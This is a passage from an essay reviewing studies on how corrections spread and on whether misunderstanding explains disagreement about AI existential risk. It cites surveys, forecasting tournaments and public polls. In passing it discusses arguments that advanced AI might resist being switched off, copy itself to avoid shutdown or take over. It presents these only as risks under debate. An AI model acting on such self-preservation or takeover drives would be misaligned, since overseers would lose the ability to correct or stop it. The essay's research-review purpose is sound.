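Posts in the slowest group gained 13.6% more views after the note than the researchers would have expected without it. A late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped looking at. Slaughter and colleagues caution that the comparison between groups isn't causal, since posts that get quick notes may differ from the rest in other ways.

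In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions by another method and with more data. Using 237,180 posts from a 20-month period, they matched posts that had displayed notes with similar posts that hadn't, and compared the changes in reposting. Notes cut subsequent reposts by 61.2% but total reposts by only 14.9%. Of the reposts a post received in its first 36 hours, half typically came within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared before half of those reposts had occurred. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

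A note can more than halve later sharing of a post but hardly change the total if most of the sharing has already happened. This helps to explain why earlier research seemed contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions one analysis that found a large effect on spread and another, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. Chuai and colleagues attribute the null result to the early phase of the programme, when its overall effect was smaller.

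Notes seem to be getting faster, at least on health posts. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note on a misleading health post, and another 7.2 hours before the volunteers reached a verdict. In *Better with Experience* (2026), the first note took between 6.1 and 7.1 hours, depending on whether the post contained text, images or other media, but the verdict still took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours. The samples may not be comparable. Both papers propose using AI to write notes sooner, which would reduce the effort of refutation that Brandolini described, but *Better with Experience* acknowledges that faster writing doesn't shorten the wait for ratings.

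Replies often correct a misleading post on X long before a Community Note does. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) finds that 99.4% of misleading posts had a fact-checking comment among their replies before anyone wrote the first note. But 79% of posts with no note, and no request for one, also received such a comment within two hours, so readers can't tell that a post is wrong just because a reply disputes it.

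These studies also cover only the posts that volunteers chose to write about, and most notes never appear. An earlier version of *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reported that X had displayed only 10.1% of notes. *Beyond the Crowd* found that 87.9% of health notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. A fall in reposts also doesn't show how many people who had already seen the post later saw the note. Most views came before the note, and those viewers learned of it only if they came across the post again or heard about it some other way.

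### Whether the same people see both

Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler came closer to measuring reach in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (2020). They combined a survey of Americans with records of the websites each respondent visited in the weeks around the election. This let them check whether the people who read dubious articles also read fact-checks, which counts of clicks or shares can't show.

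Of the people who visited an untrustworthy site, 44% also visited a fact-checking site during the study, but almost none of them had read a fact-check of a specific claim in an article they had seen. The overlap hardly helped, because a person can visit a fact-checking site every day without finding the page about the story they believed.

In the working version of the paper, Nyhan (2018) and his co-authors estimated that the tenth of Americans whose online reading leaned furthest to the right made nearly six in ten of the visits to these sites. A correction aimed at the general public would mostly reach people who had never seen the original.

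The study's main weakness is that browsing records miss many of the corrections people see or hear. Someone could have come across one on television, through a friend or in a Facebook post they didn't click on. Fact-checkers may also never have examined many of the articles, so there may have been no correction to read. The study therefore shows that fact-checking websites reached almost none of the people who were misled, but it doesn't show that those people encountered no corrections.

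### Rebuttals and retractions in science

AI risk arguments mostly develop through papers, books and long posts that cite one another, so scholarship is a closer parallel than election news. Scholars have more time to check their sources than people on social media do, and are professionally expected to check them.

*Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, examined how later papers cited seven prominent marine science papers and their published rebuttals. The originals received 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals, and publication of a rebuttal didn't reduce an original's citations per year. Among papers that cited an original without its rebuttal, 95% accepted its thesis at face value. Of the authors who cited a rebuttal, 8% thought it agreed with the paper it attacked.

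Seven papers from one field is a small sample, and the ratio of 17 to 1 overstates the problem. Researchers cite an original paper for its data or methods as well as its conclusion, while a rebuttal is often a short comment with only its conclusion to cite. A rebuttal can also be wrong, and an author who rejects it may reasonably leave it out. Judging whether a citation accepts a thesis also involves interpretation, as the conflicting counts of misreadings of Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis showed. But disagreements over coding could not plausibly reduce the 95% to a minority.

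Failed replications are a cleaner test, because they report new evidence instead of a critic's opinion. Paul von Hippel, in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a large project published in 2015 had tried to replicate. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) examined psychology, economics and general science journals, and found that after a finding failed to replicate, 12% of its later citations acknowledged the failure.

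Neither result proves that researchers ignored the truth, since one failed replication doesn't establish that a finding is false. The 2015 project also reported all its replication attempts in a single article that wasn't linked to the original papers, so a psychologist who looked up one of those papers could easily have missed it. This seems to partly explain the tiny citation rate.

A retraction is usually attached to the paper it corrects, because the journal marks the paper itself. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), by Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát, tracked mentions of 3,851 retracted papers on social media, in the news and on reference sites such as Wikipedia, and compared these papers with others from the same journals by similar authors. The papers that journals later retracted had received more attention after publication than the others.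 By the time of the retraction, people had mostly finished discussing the findings and were discussing the retraction instead.

Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does little to reduce attention to bad papers, because little attention remains by the time a paper is retracted. Community Notes show the same pattern, over hours rather than months or years. The study's weakness is that it counts mentions rather than following readers, so it can't show whether people who read about a finding in a newspaper later saw news of the retraction. Journals also retract some papers for reasons, such as plagiarism, that don't make the findings false.

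One encouraging result is that tweets about papers that journals later retracted were more critical than tweets about the comparison papers, so some readers had noticed the problems. But as with the replies on X, few people who came across the findings elsewhere would have seen these criticisms.

Nobody seems to have done a study like Banobi's for AI risk. Turner's theorems on power-seeking would be a good place to begin, because he has publicly asked people not to use them as evidence about real AI systems. A researcher could count how many later papers cite them as such evidence and how many of those mention his request.

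### A correction that became a legend

A correction that spreads widely can still be wrong. Ole Bjørn Rekdal, a Norwegian anthropologist, traces the best-known example in *Academic urban legends* (2014).

Many people believe that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The usual correction is that a nineteenth-century researcher misplaced a decimal point, which made the iron content look ten times as high as it was. In some versions, this is why the cartoon character Popeye eats spinach. Terence Hamblin told the story in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981 without giving a source, and scholars then cited him, including in a 1995 article about how careless citation spreads false data. When the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for evidence of the misplaced decimal point, he found none.

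Unlike most corrections, the story is surprising, takes one sentence to tell, and makes the teller look better informed than everybody else. Its spread also fits Juul and Ugander's result, because a false correction that people enjoy repeating should spread like any other enjoyable falsehood. Rekdal argues that the story survived in academic writing because authors copied one another's references without reading the sources.

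Rekdal's paper follows a single case, chosen because it was remarkable, so it can't show how often corrections go wrong this way. But the process should worry anyone who corrects arguments about AI. The historical note on the paperclip maximizer also replaces a familiar story with a surprising account of where it came from, and it too depends on a document that nobody has found. Yudkowsky's account may well be accurate, unlike the decimal point story, but people have already repeated it without the words "Yudkowsky has since stated", and each repetition makes it harder to see what the evidence is.

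### When corrections did travel

The corrections with the best record appeared in the same place as the error. Placement seems to matter more than the corrector's authority, since volunteers wrote the Community Notes, while professional fact-checkers publishing on their own websites reached almost none of the people they needed to reach. X also automatically adds a note to other posts that contain the same image or link. This is a large improvement, because volunteers need to write the correction only once and it then reaches new audiences along with the error. But it works only for exact copies, and wouldn't catch an argument retold in new words, which is how arguments usually drift.

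A correction's timing matters as much as its placement. Notes in the fastest quarter cut total reposts by 24.9%, while those in the slowest quarter had a negligible effect, even though they were also in the right place. Yudkowsky responded to the distorted versions of his TIME article within one or two days, which is quick for an author but would usually be too late on X to affect most of the sharing. News articles probably keep attracting readers for longer than posts do, since people find them through searches for years. An author who misses the first day can still reach those later readers if the publication changes the article.

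Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by 68.2% among users who had never interacted with the post's author, and by 58.6% among those who had. Slaughter and colleagues found a related pattern: after a note, cascades became shallower than their size alone would explain. Both results suggest that a correction works best on people who encounter a claim at some distance from its source and have no loyalty to whoever posted it. Many people who hear about AI risk from a passing headline are in that position.

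Plain writing may help too. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% cut in later reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade reading level. Notes of two or three sentences did slightly better than shorter or longer ones. These are correlations, and complicated errors may need complicated notes. But two or three sentences are enough for most corrections AI writers have needed, such as "The authors' median was 2028, not 2027. It has since moved to 2030."

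A correction can also work by getting the error removed. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes had scored just above and just below the threshold for display, and estimate that a displayed note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 94.3%. Deletion keeps later readers from seeing the post, but it also removes the note, so people who had already read the post can no longer find the correction where they found the claim. Newspapers avoid this by keeping the article and adding a correction to it. AI 2027's correction appeared on the project's own website, where people who had read about the supposed seven-year delay in The Independent had no particular reason to look.

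## Whether misunderstanding explains disagreement about AI risk

A correction only tells readers what someone argued. Corrections would resolve much of the dispute over AI risk if people on each side mostly reject distorted versions of the other side's arguments, but much less of it if they know the arguments and find them unconvincing. If misunderstanding is the main cause, people who learn what the other side argues should move towards its view. Several groups of researchers have looked for signs of this.

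### What AI experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a Cambridge fellowship.

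Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

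Most of these experts knew little or nothing, at least by name, about instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Bostrom's explanation of why an AI might resist being switched off. But Field's abstract exaggerates this. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when that was the share who knew it well or fairly well. Someone who reads only the abstract will conclude that 79% had never heard of the idea, but the true figure is at most 63%.

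People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

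Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises, perhaps because public debate presents cartoonish versions of the worry, as in the *Terminator* films. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field's survey "shows" that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" how much exposure they have had to the main safety considerations. This drops Field's "may" and treats a correlation as a cause.

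### Why familiarity and concern might go together

Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about AI safety. Someone who takes a job in the field will learn its vocabulary and spend the day with worried colleagues, and either could explain that person's views.

A small group can also create a correlation across a whole sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. Suppose the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. Both numbers are guesses. These few people alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among academics or engineers.

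Knowing a term is also different from understanding an argument. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Some people evidently accept much of the idea without knowing its name. Others may have learned a distorted version and say they know it well, but Field didn't ask anyone to explain it.

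Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which leaves open whether longer study would change people's minds.

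Respondents also named what they saw as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people think AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another that people think they can turn AI off if it behaves badly. Each is close to what somebody on the other side sincerely believes. People who say their opponents misunderstand the issue may only mean that their opponents are wrong.

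### Researchers who heard the arguments in person

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates also presented two arguments to the researchers, who were divided over both. One was about AI failing to do exactly what its designers intended, and the other was about AI having an incentive to avoid being shut off.

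Some of the interviewed researchers' objections suggest that they had missed part of the argument. A common reply was that developers wouldn't give an AI an objective that caused such problems. That answers the worry about outer misalignment, but not the worry that training could produce a goal nobody chose. Other researchers said that companies would test AI systems and catch the problems before release. This reply directly disputes the claim that the danger would get past developers, so it isn't a misreading. The interview questions may also have caused some confusion, because they included the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail" to optimize exactly what their designers intended, without the conditions that careful versions of the argument include.

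Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are more encouraging than those of Field's experiment, and a long conversation may well do more than a short text. But there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be in either direction. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed theirs.

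Gates and a colleague then asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory texts and talks (*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*). The researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt best and Joseph Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI least.

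The ratings measured how much people liked each text, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it changed their minds. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, which may be why they were easy to agree with. Someone choosing introductory material by these ratings could pick a popular text that leaves out the disputed argument.

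In a more recent and much larger survey, over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But asking about the biggest worry can't establish that, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about disinformation. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

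### Two months of argument

The best test of what happens when opponents understand each other comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the risks of various global disasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither changed the other's views much. Scott Alexander and others suspected that many participants had never properly understood the arguments about AI.

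The institute designed a second project partly to test that suspicion, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for predictions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

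Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Nearly all of the change came from the worried side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, so they were responding to the news rather than to the sceptics. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the worried side.

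Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the gap remained. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The worried participants knew that sceptics doubt long chains of theory and think it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the worried participants expect rapid progress and consider alignment an unsolved technical problem.

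The match wasn't perfect. A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This omission may matter a good deal because each side starts from a different default. Disaster is improbable if it requires ten unlikely steps, but likely if safety requires them. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The researchers themselves judged the lists, which is an easier test than persuading opponents that you share their view.

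### What they still disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about other outcomes, and on some of them the two groups were much closer:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
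| Will AI cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force that determines the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

Both the sceptics and the worried participants expected powerful AI this century and saw a substantial chance that it would eventually go very badly. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected more general ones. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the thought that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

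The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but would have changed their minds if AI systems had demonstrated dangerous abilities. A clearer statement of Bostrom's argument wouldn't give people like them that evidence. Even new evidence might not bring the groups together quickly. One of the best tests Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

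One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the worried side relied on such arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since history can't supply the evidence. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if an argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. The forecasters' records deserve some weight, but they come mostly from questions about the next two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, five years earlier than the specialists expected and ten years earlier than the sceptical superforecasters did.

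The project can't show how much misunderstanding matters among people in general. It had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed sharply and could explain themselves well. The sceptics had already been through the four-month tournament, so they may have lost their worst misconceptions before the researchers recorded the starting figures. The result suggests that a large disagreement can persist even after people understand each other fairly well.

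Understanding each other's arguments did reveal some agreement that the two sides' probability estimates don't show. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. A correction that explains this could help the two sides work together on policy, even if nobody's estimate changes.

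Differing definitions account for some of the remaining confusion. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a world in which AI ruled over billions of living people wouldn't qualify. One worried participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely relative to catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes how often people use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, citing a 2023 article by Yoshua Bengio as an example. Two people can fully understand each other's arguments and still give very different numbers because they are estimating different things.

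### What the public thinks the argument is

Most people who have heard of AI risk have never spent 80 hours on it, so misreading could matter much more among the public. The most direct evidence comes from an older American survey about a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting the statement. Many thought other threats were more urgent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Only 5% argued that AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. Those who objected that AI isn't sentient were responding to a distorted version of the argument, since Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI to feel anything. But a brief survey answer can't show everything a person believes,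 and some of those who simply said that extinction wouldn't happen may have been picturing a robot uprising.

Recent polls measure whether people accept the conclusion of the AI risk argument, but not how they understand the argument itself. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a May and June poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this result, because a voter can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it. The poll does suggest that many people are already persuaded enough of the danger to support action, but need a reason to put it ahead of other problems.

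Two studies of messages about AI risk are similarly limited, since neither shows whether anyone understood why an AI might become dangerous. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several campaign themes on 1,063 people and found that existential risk motivated them least, while jobs and children motivated them most. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment with more than 10,000 people in which stories about future catastrophes raised concern, but present harms worried people more.

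Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a message that cited warnings of catastrophic risks from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as a reason to worry. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The message appealed to authority instead of explaining the danger, so conservatives who rejected it may never have heard the argument. Respondents supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which fits the sceptical forecasters' view that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is.

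Two studies gave people a fuller case. In one, according to Pulse Augur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk, some with counterarguments and some without. Estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3% among people who saw no counterarguments, while those who saw them lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also made a significant difference to the results, so this small rise deserves little weight.

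*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found larger changes. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

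| How much they had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved into the next one.

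Newcomers changed most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn. But people who had heard more about the arguments weren't noticeably more worried before the event, and they were somewhat less worried than the newcomers afterwards. This is the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey and another reason to doubt that familiarity with the arguments reliably produces concern. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and already rated the risk far higher than most AI researchers do. The study also had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also a co-author of the study.

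The Harvard survey had no question about what people thought the argument was, so the newcomers may have corrected a misconception, heard a new argument or simply found Soares persuasive. None of these surveys and experiments measured whether people had seen a correction, such as Yudkowsky's note on wishes or the AI 2027 authors' table of forecasts, or whether seeing it changed their view of AI risk.
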